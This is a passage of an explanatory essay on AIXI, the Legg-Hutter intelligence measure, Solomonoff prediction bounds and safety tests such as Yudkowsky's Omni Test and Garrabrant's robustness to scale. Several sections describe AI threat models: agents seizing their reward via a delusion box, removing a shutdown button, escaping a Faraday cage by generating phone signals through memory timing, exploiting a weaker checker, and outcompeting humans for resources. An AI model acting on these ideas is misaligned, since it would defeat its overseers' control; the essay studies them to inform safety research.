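An upper limit needs a scale, and Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) provides one. They take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Each environment comes with its own rewards, so it is a task as well as a place. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write the score of a policy $\pi$ as

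$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi},\qquad w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

Here $V_\nu^{\pi}$ is the policy's expected reward in environment $\nu$, on a scale from 0 to 1, with later rewards counting for less. $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies the environment, so simple environments get more weight. The sum covers every computable environment.

AIXI has the highest possible score. A policy's average reward over all these environments equals its expected reward in a single mixture environment $\xi$, which behaves like each $\nu$ with probability $w_\nu$. So $\Upsilon(\pi)=V_\xi^{\pi}$, and AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises expected reward in $\xi$.

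The proof is short because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from the theory of AIXI, so AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent. The case for AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence depends on whether the measure is a good definition of intelligence.

The agent with the highest average score also may not earn the highest reward in every environment. In the lever example above, testing lever B first gives the better average, but it earns less than always pulling A if $p_1$ is true, which is four times as likely as $p_3$.

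For the same reason, Genewein and colleagues accept that a more specialised algorithm, such as a large neural network, may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it eventually as the benchmarks become more general, if both have learned from the same data. A fair comparison would set AIXI against a network together with its training method, because a trained network has already learned from a great deal of data and AIXI starts with none.

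Nobody can calculate a real system's score exactly because the measure, like AIXI, is incomputable. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) therefore worked on an approximation that could serve as a practical test.

### How much worse than the best predictor?

The firmest results about the limit concern prediction. Suppose a predictor $\nu$ reads a sequence $x$ one bit at a time and gives a probability to each next bit. Multiplying the probabilities it gave to the bits that occurred yields $\nu(x)$, its probability for the whole sequence. Its log loss is

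$$L(\nu,x)=\log_2\frac{1}{\nu(x)},$$

measured in bits. A predictor that gives every correct bit a probability of one half loses one bit each time, and a predictor that is always certain and right loses nothing.

Now combine many predictors into a mixture, $\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\nu_i(x)$, where $w_i$ is the prior weight of predictor $i$. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

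$$\xi(x)\ge w_i\,\nu_i(x).$$

Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

$$L(\xi,x)\le L(\nu_i,x)+\log_2\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

The mixture's loss exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most the logarithm of one over that predictor's weight. This bound requires no assumption about where the data come from, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them.

For a predictor with a weight of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, the mixture's extra loss is at most 20 bits, however long the sequence is. Over a million bits of data, that averages at most 0.00002 bits per prediction. If this predictor is always certain and right, the mixture can give the correct next bit a probability of one half or less at most 20 times, because it loses at least one bit each time.

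In Solomonoff induction the predictors are programs, and the extra loss relative to any one of them is at most roughly that program's length in bits. For a one-megabyte program, this is about eight million bits, which would hardly matter over trillions of bits of data but makes the bound useless on a short record. With that reservation, Solomonoff induction is an upper limit on prediction, since no computable predictor can beat it by more than a fixed amount.

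### What the limit implies for superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues place human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI on one scale, using the Legg-Hutter measure as a guide without trying to calculate it. Human-level AI matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. AIXI is the end point, which increasingly powerful superintelligences could approach but not reach.

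The paper's fundamental limits, which would keep superintelligence from being omniscient or omnipotent, only partly apply to AIXI, as the table below shows.

| Limit on superintelligence | Example | Does AIXI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Physics of computation | Signals can't outrun light, and erasing information takes energy | No, it computes outside the world |
| Real time | Experiments on organisms or economies take as long as they take | Yes, it has to wait for each percept |
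| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible with finite space and energy | Yes, its actions have only the effects that the environment allows |
| Ignorance | Measurements have finite precision | Yes, it knows only what its percepts reveal |
| Complexity of problems | Some problems may need too many steps to solve exactly | No, steps cost it nothing |
| Logic | No program can solve the halting problem | Not this one, since it would have to solve it |

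AIXI is a much better guide to the limits of evidence than to the limits of computation. If a record doesn't contain enough information to settle a question, no machine can reliably settle it from that record. But even if AIXI could work out an answer from the record, a real machine might not be able to, because the calculation might take longer than the universe will last. Genewein and colleagues count maximum data efficiency among the limits that the theory describes precisely.

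### Seizing the reward

The theory of AIXI also made one safety problem precise. AIXI's formula adds up the rewards in its percepts, and no term in it represents what the designers wanted the rewards to stand for. If some action would permanently fix the reward signal at its maximum, the formula favours that action. The wiki entry *Delusion Box* credits Yudkowsky with an early version of this argument.

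In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau modelled the problem by placing a device called the delusion box between the agent and the rest of the world. With each action, the agent can send the box a program, which the box applies to the next observation before the agent receives it. The agent can therefore make itself observe anything, including a perfect reward.

Ring and Orseau calculated when a reward-maximising agent would use the box. Rewards range from 0 to 1. Let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to the existence of the box, and let $\bar r$ be the reward it expects without using it. If the agent uses the box, it can expect at least $P$. If it doesn't, it can expect at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay the full reward. It will therefore use the box at the latest when

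$$P>P\bar r+(1-P),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects half the maximum reward will use the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, while an agent that expects 0.9 of the maximum may wait until it is about 91% sure.

They also considered three agents with other aims. An agent that uses its observations to tell whether it has reached its goal will program the box to show it the right ones. An agent whose goal is to predict its inputs correctly will make the box produce a sequence it can always predict. Only the agent whose goal is to learn as much as possible about its environment has a reason to avoid constant use of the box, because the box hides information about that environment. The problem can therefore affect any agent whose aim a forged observation would satisfy, whether or not that aim is reward.

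In a second model, the world can also rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau examined a special case in which the code either stays intact or becomes a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and gets no reward. An intact agent can use the box to give itself the full reward of 1 at every step, so maximising reward and surviving become the same aim. The argument applies to an agent that already knows its environment, but Ring and Orseau thought it reasonable to expect similar behaviour from one that has to learn.

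In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) defended this kind of work by comparing it with physics. In 1959 Richard Feynman pointed out that the laws of physics allowed people to write the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. Nobody could do it then, but in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area. Muehlhauser and Hibbard's closest precedent for safety is from 1973, when Butler Lampson used theoretical models to identify the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from leaking the data it handles. Computer security researchers then worked on it. A mathematical model may reveal a fault shared by a class of future systems before any of them exists to be tested.

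The comparison with Feynman is imperfect because he relied on laws that apply to every device, while Ring and Orseau's conclusions apply only to machines with the aims they describe. Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledge that they are stretching the idea of exploratory engineering. They exclude the original AIXI from it because an incomputable agent can't be built, and rely instead on computable variants. They report that the results don't depend on infinite computation.

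The analysis also led to proposed remedies. Hibbard showed in 2012 that an agent can avoid the problem if it has some prior knowledge of its environment and judges outcomes by its internal model of the world instead of a reward signal. Daniel Dewey proposed agents that treat their observations as evidence about what people want. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues used causal diagrams to study when an agent has a reason to tamper with its reward and which designs remove that reason.

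*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) explains why more training may not solve the problem. Imagine a person who presses a button to reward a robot whenever a room is tidy. The robot could conclude that either the tidiness or the button press earns the reward, because everything it has observed fits both hypotheses. It can test them by pressing the button while the room is messy. If a reward arrives, the tidiness hypothesis is wrong. But no observation can refute the hypothesis that the sending of the reward itself is what counts.

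The argument depends on several assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person, including hypotheses about where its rewards come from. It must have no strong built-in preference for the interpretation its designers intended. It must also expect to gain more from the test than it loses, and be able to overcome people who try to stop it. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the larger conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy. Cohen and colleagues discuss several possible ways to avoid this, such as agents that care only about the near future or that imitate people, but have concerns about all of them.

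This is the best example of a safety result from studying the limit. The result doesn't depend on infinite computing power, but it assumes that the agent plans to maximise reward. AIXI does so by definition, but a neural network trained with rewards may have learned to pursue something else.

### How a bad prior can make AIXI do almost anything

The most damaging technical objection concerns the choice of programming language. For prediction, changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant, because a translator of fixed length can turn programs in one language into programs in another. Leike and Hutter proved that no such guarantee holds for AIXI.

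The main example is the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, such as always pulling lever A, there is an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The dogmatic prior uses a language in which this environment has 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture of all environments.

1. While the agent obeys, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions, so experience never changes their relative weights.
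2. If the agent disobeys, it expects no further reward with probability 100/101 and at best the maximum reward of 1 with probability 1/101. Disobeying is therefore worth less than 0.01.
3. The agent will keep obeying as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01.

AIXI reasons faultlessly here, and more computing power would not help, because it can't discover that the threat is empty without risking the punishment. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. The dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem, because threats about later rewards don't affect its choices.

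Other priors cause different failures. The indifference prior makes all policies equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds the Gödel prior, which stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, from taking any action.

These results also affect the Legg-Hutter measure, because its weights depend on the choice of programming language. An AIXI built with one language can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses another. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, gets almost the highest possible score on some version of the measure. Leike and Hutter therefore call AIXI a "relative theory" of intelligence.

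Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, which weakens an older defence of AIXI that did not depend on the choice of language. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some, and Hutter had proved that AIXI meets this condition. Every policy meets it because, wherever a rival policy acts differently, some computable environment rewards the original policy's choice forever and punishes the rival's.

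It is hard to rule out these languages as too contrived for anyone to choose. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to require short translators to and from some standard language, but this leaves open how to choose the standard. The requirement also may not exclude every dogmatic prior. Running the standard language on the dogmatic one in the example takes only about seven extra bits. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, but a policy such as doing nothing has a very short description.

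The underlying problem is that an agent that values early rewards more than late ones has to stop exploring before it has learned enough to overcome its prior. Researchers can add exploration, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss another agent, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the optimum whatever the language. But BayesExp must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also approach the optimum on average by falling into a trap it can't escape, since performing optimally inside the trap may be easy even if the agent gets almost no reward there.

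### Measuring simplicity from what the learner already knows

The dispute about languages raises the question of why short programs should get more weight at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's attempt to relate intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

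Ebtekar and colleagues respond by asking how accessible a predictor is from the information a learner already has, rather than how simple it is in an absolute sense. They call this existing information the learner's information vantage point. The text of *Hamlet*, for example, is long, but someone with an internet connection can retrieve it with a short command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only its title. Similarly, a modern programmer can use a large software library in one line of code, so programs that call the library count as short.

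In the formal version, a universal computer can read a string $q$ that contains all this background information. Let $M^q$ be Solomonoff induction on that computer, and let $\mu_p$ be a rival predictor with code $p$. For any data $x$, their main theorem implies

$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\le MI^q(p:x)+c,$$

where

$$MI^q(p:x)=\log_2\frac{M^{p\oplus q}(x)}{M^q(x)}$$

is the algorithmic mutual information. It measures how many bits of loss Solomonoff induction would save on $x$ if it could read $p$ as well as $q$, with $p\oplus q$ standing for the two strings together. The constant $c$ depends only on the universal computer.

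The proof has two steps. Solomonoff induction with access to $p$ can run the rival's program, so it does at most a constant worse than the rival. Adding $q$ worsens its performance by at most another constant, because it need not use $q$. The remaining difference between having both strings and having only $q$ is the mutual information.

$M^q$ will lose about 1,000 bits on a record of 1,000 fair coin tosses. A rival program that already contains the results will lose none, which the theorem allows because the rival's code has 1,000 bits of information about the data. Nobody could have written that program beforehand except by luck, and Ebtekar and colleagues prove that no short program can create such information.

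The theorem also improves on the mixture bound, which grows with the full length of the rival's code. If that code contains a long string of random bits unrelated to the data, the mixture bound includes every one of them, whereas mutual information measures only the information the code contains about the data.

This is a good reply where prediction is concerned. A learner with a better programming language can put an interpreter for it in $q$, so the original choice of language matters much less. But Leike and Hutter's objection was about action, and the theorem covers only prediction. An agent that has never pulled lever B can predict lever A perfectly and still miss a better reward from B. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent with $M^q$ as its prior will explore enough to discover that reward.

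It also leaves out computing time. $M^q$ has as much time as it needs, and Ebtekar and colleagues put the trade-off between time and data beyond their scope, though they explain why it is hard. For any predictor a computer can run, there is another that takes about as long and confidently predicts the opposite. On data that suit the second predictor, the first can fall behind without limit. Adding the second to a mixture takes more time and produces a new predictor with its own opposite. A practical system could aim for the theorem's guarantee against rivals that use far less computing power, but not against all rivals that use as much. Whether today's language models come close to Solomonoff induction is a separate, empirical question.

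### From Pac-Man to newer universal agents

In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built a runnable approximation of AIXI that could play Pac-Man and other simple games. It sampled possible futures instead of examining them all. The approach has not scaled up to modern AI. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the theory has not been the main driver of recent progress, and that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing computing power to improve steadily.

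Later theory has moved closer to the methods that engineers use. AIXI builds a model of its environment and plans with it, while much practical reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning that it learns directly which actions tend to lead to reward. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, introduced AIQI, the first model-free agent proven to behave near-optimally in general environments. AIQI uses universal induction to predict the total reward that will follow each possible action. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small fixed probability it acts at random. Kim and Lee also tested a computable approximation.

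The proof requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the true pattern of its own rewards, which is difficult because that pattern depends on how AIQI behaves. If this condition holds, AIQI in the long run gets arbitrarily close to the best reward still available in every environment of the class. AIXI does not achieve this, and neither does any agent that never acts at random. AIXI still has the highest expected reward under its prior, a measure that counts early rewards as well as late ones. Which agent is the upper limit therefore depends on how performance is measured.

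## The case for testing safety against an all-knowing, all-powerful system

AIXI's supporters use an idealised agent to mark the limit of what machines could achieve, whereas Yudkowsky uses one in his Omni Test to check whether a design is safe. If an AI would cause a catastrophe once it was omniscient and omnipotent, he wants its designer to treat this as a bug, however unlikely the AI is to gain such powers. The test applies only to AIs meant to act in the real world. An AI can pass by stopping to consult its users, even if it makes no good use of unlimited power.

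Yudkowsky argues that if an AI would be dangerous with unlimited knowledge and power, it is harmless only because it lacks some knowledge or ability. He would rather its designers wrote a different program than relied on a guess about its limits, because it is hard to be confident about how powerful an advanced AI could become or how quickly it could react.

He draws a comparison with rocket software. Suppose NASA found that its code would crash, and the engines explode, if four planets lined up. Even if its engineers expected no such alignment for a hundred years, they wouldn't ignore the flaw. They would conclude that the code handled some general case wrongly, since correct code shouldn't destroy the rocket wherever the planets are. Likewise, the Omni Test evaluates an AI's design and doesn't assume that any AI will become omniscient or omnipotent.

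*AI safety mindset*, a wiki entry that treats the Omni Test as a special case of a broader attitude, illustrates that attitude with OpenBSD, an operating system built for security. Its developers treat any bug that can crash the system as a security flaw, because a crash shows that the code doesn't stay within its intended bounds. According to the entry, this approach might be a poor use of time for a word processor, whose makers can wait for customers to complain, but it suits space probes and nuclear reactors, whose makers can't wait for a failure before fixing its cause.

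### Pausing, and planning from a list

In one common safety plan, programmers watch an AI for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button if they see one. This fails if a gain happens faster than a person can react. Yudkowsky would instead have the AI detect new capabilities itself and pause until a programmer approves their use. An AI that suddenly gained unlimited power might have no safe way to use it, but the AI could still detect that something strange had happened, save its state and stop.

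His other example concerns how an AI chooses among plans. Suppose the designers of a purchasing agent have examined 1,000 plans and rejected 50. If the agent is only barred from the rejected plans, it can use the other 950, along with a million more if a new ability opens them up. If it is instead limited to a list of the 950 permitted plans, it can't use any of the new ones until its users add them. Nobody can list every acceptable plan, so Yudkowsky proposes that the AI generalise conservatively from plans its users have approved. If it generalises too broadly, it would still allow some of the new plans.

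The self-pausing design has a similar weak point. Its designers no longer have to guess how capable the AI will become, but they must build a detector that keeps working when the AI's capability jumps. Yudkowsky says only that detection ought to be possible.

The AI must also have no reason to get round the pause. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* explains why this is hard to arrange, using the example of an AI that fetches coffee and has a shutdown button. The AI can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to remove the button. If its designers also give it the goal of keeping the button, it has a reason to stop people pressing it. If they make it want the button pressed whenever people want to press it, it has a reason to change what people want. If they make it want to shut down after a press, it may first build another agent to fetch the coffee. The designers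 also can't rely on the AI deferring to people who know more than it does, because nobody knows more than an omniscient AI. Arbital calls the general problem a major open one, so the Omni Test sets a standard that nobody yet knows how to meet for an AI that pursues goals across the whole world.

### Where estimates of capability belong

Yudkowsky is still willing to rely on estimates of an AI's real powers in a second line of defence. Designers might first build an AI that doesn't seek unapproved channels to the outside world, then put its hardware in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The cage depends on assumptions about physics and about the AI's powers. The designers should assume that every such precaution will fail when they design the AI itself, but they should plan the precautions for an AI that has turned out badly and has only realistic powers.

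Arbital compares the cage to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts, but they don't let the core melt just because the shell is there. Designers who relied on the cage alone would have to block every escape route the AI might find, and its search might cover strategies they never considered. For instance, an AI might produce mobile phone signals by timing its use of memory. On this view, an AI that searches for a way to escape already has a faulty design, even if the search finds nothing.

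An AI that looks for ways past its safeguards is worrying even at its present level of capability, so this part of the case doesn't need the idealised agent. Imagining that a design has unlimited power is a way to discover, before anyone builds it, that it would behave like this.

### Robustness to scale

The Omni Test covers only one change, from the AI's actual capability to unlimited capability. In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) asks whether a safety proposal would still work, or at least fail gracefully, if the AI's capability also changed in other ways. He distinguishes robustness to scaling up, to scaling down, and to relative scale.

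A proposal is robust to scaling up if it doesn't depend on the AI being too weak to cause trouble. One way to check is to imagine that the AI actually maximises whatever it is optimising for. Garrabrant describes designers who restrict an AI so that the best way to reach its goal has a side effect they like. For example, a company might reward an AI for sales and add rules that make good service the easiest way to sell. A more capable AI may find a way round the rules, and the good service would disappear.

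Robustness to relative scale matters when a system has several parts that check one another. In Garrabrant's example, one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If the suggester becomes much more capable than the checker, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

In a comment on Garrabrant's post, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi doubted that this kind is as fundamental as the other two, because parts trained in the same way should usually have similar abilities. A reader named Paul had raised a similar doubt under Yudkowsky's entry. Paul didn't expect large gaps in power to develop unnoticed, and thought designers could say fairly precisely how small a gap had to be. The reply was that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead, and then limit that part or shut down. Such a monitor seems worth having whoever is right about how often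 gaps occur, if it takes few resources and the stronger part can't deceive it.

### Safe at the limit and dangerous below it

Robustness to scaling down means that a proposal doesn't depend on the AI being powerful enough. Garrabrant imagines a system that predicts what people would approve of and acts on the predictions. At the limit of capability, its predictions are perfect and it does only what those people would approve of. A weaker version makes mistakes, which can multiply if the system stacks many predicted people together so that each prediction builds on the last. Suppose each prediction is right 99% of the time, the errors are independent, and one error spoils the result. A chain of 100 predictions is then right only about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$). Garrabrant warns that the system could end up optimising for a seemingly random goal.

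This system would pass the Omni Test, at least if human approval is a good enough guide to safety. It could still do great harm at any level people are likely to build, so passing the test does not guarantee that a system is safe.

A design can also be safe with unlimited knowledge and power but dangerous with less, even if it makes no mistakes. Let $R$ be the set of outcomes an AI can reach, and suppose the AI picks the outcome $o$ in $R$ with the highest utility $u(o)$, which here is the number of diseases cured.

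| What the AI does | Diseases cured | Acceptable? | Capability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in the laboratory it has | 3 | Yes | Low |
| Hijacks other people's computers for its research | 5 | No | Medium |
| Brings about the cures directly, with no side effects | 10 | Yes | Unlimited |

With low capability the AI can reach only the first outcome, with intermediate capability it hijacks the computers, and with unlimited capability it prefers the last outcome. An omnipotent agent can choose its ends directly, so it never needs to take anything as a means. Imagining omnipotence therefore reveals harm in an AI's final goals, but can hide harm that a weaker AI would do in pursuit of them. This design would pass the test of imagining the AI omnipotent, but it would violate Yudkowsky's wider rule against searching for harmful strategies.

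Shimi at first saw little value in robustness to scaling down, because it seemed useful only for criticising solutions that work at the limit, and nobody had one. He later came to think it mattered more, because it also applies to arguments that one problem reduces to another. Some researchers had argued that making AI safe reduces to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, since people who could read all of an AI's thoughts would catch every dangerous plan. Shimi replied that this holds only if interpretability is complete or nearly so. Very good interpretability may still miss a dangerous plan, so researchers need other approaches as well. He applied the same check to the claim that aligning one AI with one person would be enough, because that AI could then work out how many AIs and many people should get along. This would require the AI to learn and pursue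 the person's values in full, not just do what the person asks without killing anyone.

When one reader pointed out that Garrabrant had discussed weaker AIs, not weaker methods, Shimi agreed that he was extending the idea. The extension seems reasonable, because in both cases an argument about a perfect version leaves open what happens with an imperfect one.

### Must a design be safe at levels it will never reach?

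An obvious objection is that the Omni Test rejects some designs that would be safe at every level of capability anyone could attain. Let $C$ be the highest capability that an AI will in fact reach, and $c^*$ the level at which its design becomes dangerous. The risk is roughly

$$P(C>c^*).$$

A safety argument based on evidence about capability works only if this probability is small. The Omni Test does not depend on the probability, because it checks only whether the design would be safe with unlimited knowledge and power.

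The strength of the objection depends on $c^*$. If a design becomes dangerous only once the AI can send signals faster than light, the probability of that happening is close to zero, and rejecting the design may mean giving up something useful for no benefit. If it becomes dangerous once the AI can outwit the people who monitor it, the probability is much harder to estimate. Tests might show that the current AI can't do this, but they are weak evidence about the next version. Yudkowsky would add that failure at any level of capability points to a flaw that could also cause trouble at lower levels. That is likely when the failure comes from the AI's goals, but less likely when it depends on one impossible power.

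Garrabrant is more willing to compromise than Yudkowsky. He worries about any proposal that isn't robust to scale, partly because he thinks AI is early on a curve that rises steeply before it levels off, so large differences in capability could appear quickly. But he also says robustness to scale is very difficult to achieve, and that people may have to rely on systems without it and take care not to push them too far. He asks only that they realise they are relying on such systems.

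The test is also harder to apply to neural networks. *AI safety mindset* argues that programmers write the algorithm themselves and so have no reason to write one that would hurt them. But the developers of a neural network write the training procedure, and the network's behaviour emerges from training. They can't tell its goals from the code, so they often can't say what it would do with unlimited power. A designer can still apply the test to an explicit proposal, such as a reward or a rule for choosing plans. For a trained network, the most likely result is that nobody knows what it would do, which Yudkowsky would also count against it.

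### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Some critics argue that real limits on knowledge should reassure people about advanced AI. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* bases this argument on chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny differences grow exponentially. These limits add to those Genewein and colleagues list, such as the speed of light.

In AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works through a simple case in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks of radius $R$ that are at least a distance $L$ apart. Suppose there is a small uncertainty $db$ in how far off centre the ball will strike a disk.

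1. A ball that strikes at an angle $\theta$ is off centre by $b=R\sin\theta$, so the uncertainty in the angle is $d\theta=db/(R\cos\theta)$.
2. The ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so its direction changes by $2\theta$, and the uncertainty in its direction is $2\,d\theta$.
3. By the time it has travelled a distance $L$ to the next disk, the uncertainty in its position is at least $2L\,d\theta$, which is at least $(2L/R)\,db$.

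With disks of radius 2 cm that are 5 cm apart, each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by at least 5. An initial uncertainty of $10^{-10}$ m, about the width of an atom, grows to at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disk. Measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely would make only about four more bounces predictable, because $5^4=625$. Quantum mechanics also prevents anyone from fixing the ball's position that precisely without making its velocity less certain.

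AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the limits that chaos places on prediction to stories about superintelligence. In one, an AI in a box says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person, and a long chain of events ends with factories that kill everyone. No intelligence could plan this, because some link in the chain would be too chaotic to predict. The brain may also be partly chaotic, on timescales of less than a second. If so, an AI couldn't manipulate people by simulating their brains exactly and testing different messages on the simulations, although it could still use rules of thumb, as human manipulators do.

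The main reply is that controlling a system doesn't require predicting it far ahead. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them. They avoid the chaotic parts of the board, and become much better than other players without predicting a long series of bounces. Chaos can even help a controller. The writer Gwern, quoted by a reader at Understanding AI, argues that the instability that makes a system hard to predict also makes controlling it powerful. A small, well-timed push can have a large effect, at least for someone who can keep measuring and correcting.

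*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that the simplest form of the argument, that chaos makes planning impossible, would rule out human planning too. To establish that humans have little to fear, critics would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, and that an AI couldn't avoid or control what remains. AI Impacts concedes much of this. It thinks humans do many things badly for reasons other than chaos, and that intelligence gives some advantage even where chaos is present.

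Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues instead that markets and societies respond to whatever an AI does and would constrain it through feedback. This is a better objection to the idea of omnipotent control, because an AI can't simply work around people who are trying to stop it. But it doesn't show whether those people would succeed.

The argument from chaos shows that no real AI will be omniscient, but the Omni Test doesn't assume that one will be. The argument can still rule out particular failures that depend on long predictions about chaotic systems. If an AI could do harm only by predicting the twentieth bounce of a pinball, its designers could reasonably leave the design unchanged. But most of the failures that worry Yudkowsky, such as an AI that gains abilities faster than its programmers can react, don't require such predictions.

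### Different reasons for assuming the worst

People may propose far-fetched scenarios for quite different reasons. Shlegeris (2021) lists six in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* and argues that researchers often confuse them. The right answer to someone who calls a scenario far-fetched depends on why it was proposed.

| Reason for assuming the worst | Answer to "that is far-fetched" |
|---|---|
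| Something is searching for the worst case | It is a rare case, but the search will find it |
| Most of the possibilities are bad | It isn't far-fetched, and we should argue about the real proportions |
| A solution to the worst case also covers easier ones | Perhaps, but solving it means we needn't know how likely it is |
| Work on bad cases makes the most difference | Perhaps, but this is where effort matters most |
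| Many unlikely failures add up | Each is unlikely, but it is worth removing them all |
| People are generally too optimistic | Plans usually go worse than their makers expect |

Suppose a safety check has 100 loopholes and its designers close 99. A hostile AI searching for a way through will probably find the last one, so the work has achieved very little. But if a random process picks one of the original 100, closing the 99 has cut the risk by 99%. Shlegeris thinks both situations arise in AI. A misaligned AI would search for loopholes, but the process that trains AIs doesn't search for misaligned ones. If half the AIs that training might produce were safe, there would be a 50% chance of getting a safe one.

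The third reason comes from cryptography. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. This is rarely true, but a method that works under that assumption also works in milder conditions. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds that the worst case is often much easier to reason about than a realistic one.

The argument about where effort matters most can also favour working on cases that are better than expected. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows a logistic curve, which is flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. A little extra progress then changes the probability of disaster $p$ in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is about 25 times larger at 50% than at 1% or 99%. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely should therefore work on cases that are worse than they expect, but someone who thinks it very likely should work on better ones. Unlikely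 failures can also add up, since a hundred independent ones with a 0.5% chance each give a 39% chance that at least one will happen.

Yudkowsky's case for the Omni Test relies mainly on the first reason. An AI that prefers some catastrophic outcome to every acceptable one may search for ways to bring it about, so its designers can't assume they are safe because few such ways exist. The planetary alignment example doesn't fit this reason, because nothing in it searches for bugs, and it doesn't fit the other five very well either. In that example, the rare case is evidence of a fault in the code, and the strength of the evidence depends on whether the same fault could cause trouble in ordinary conditions. For a trained network, Shlegeris's distinction means asking separately how often training produces a dangerous AI and whether people's safeguards would hold against one that was looking for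 a way past them.

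## The case for building limits into the model from the start

The defences of idealised agents discussed so far all remove limits first and leave later work to restore them. Some researchers think this is the wrong place to start, because they see intelligence as largely the management of scarce computation. In their view, a model with unlimited computation leaves out most of what it should explain.

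Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI, set out this view in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economists assumed that people weigh every option and pick the best. Simon wanted to replace this assumption with a model of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. He later described the subject as the study of systems that survive largely by computing effectively.

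Simon's best-known proposal is satisficing, which means searching until something good enough turns up. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) gives the example of someone who looks at hotel rooms one by one and takes the first that costs under \$150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This person may pass over an excellent \$100 room six miles away and book a mediocre one for \$149. An ideal agent would never do that, but it would have to compare every room. Rules like this save effort, and an agent may be unable to do the full calculation anyway. Simple rules are sometimes also more accurate than complex ones, because a complex rule can fit random quirks of a small sample.

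Limits can change both what agents do and how well they do it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose they play a known number of rounds. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so unbounded players both defect there. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect in that round too, and so on back to the first. But Abraham Neyman stated in 1985 that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are simple machines whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Anyone who left memory limits to be added later would have missed this possibility.

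### The best program instead of the best action

Simon's work described how limited agents behave but gave no general standard for how they should behave. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) supplies one, called bounded optimality, and compares it with three older standards.

| Standard | What the agent must get right | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | The action, without delay | Computing the action takes time |
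| Calculative rationality | The action, however long it takes to find | A chess program may need $10^{50}$ times too long |
| Metalevel rationality | The best mix of thinking and acting for each decision | Working out the best mix takes time too |
| Bounded optimality | The program, given the machine | Someone has to find the program |

Shannon's perfect chess player meets only the second standard, since it would eventually return the right move but would lose on time in a tournament.

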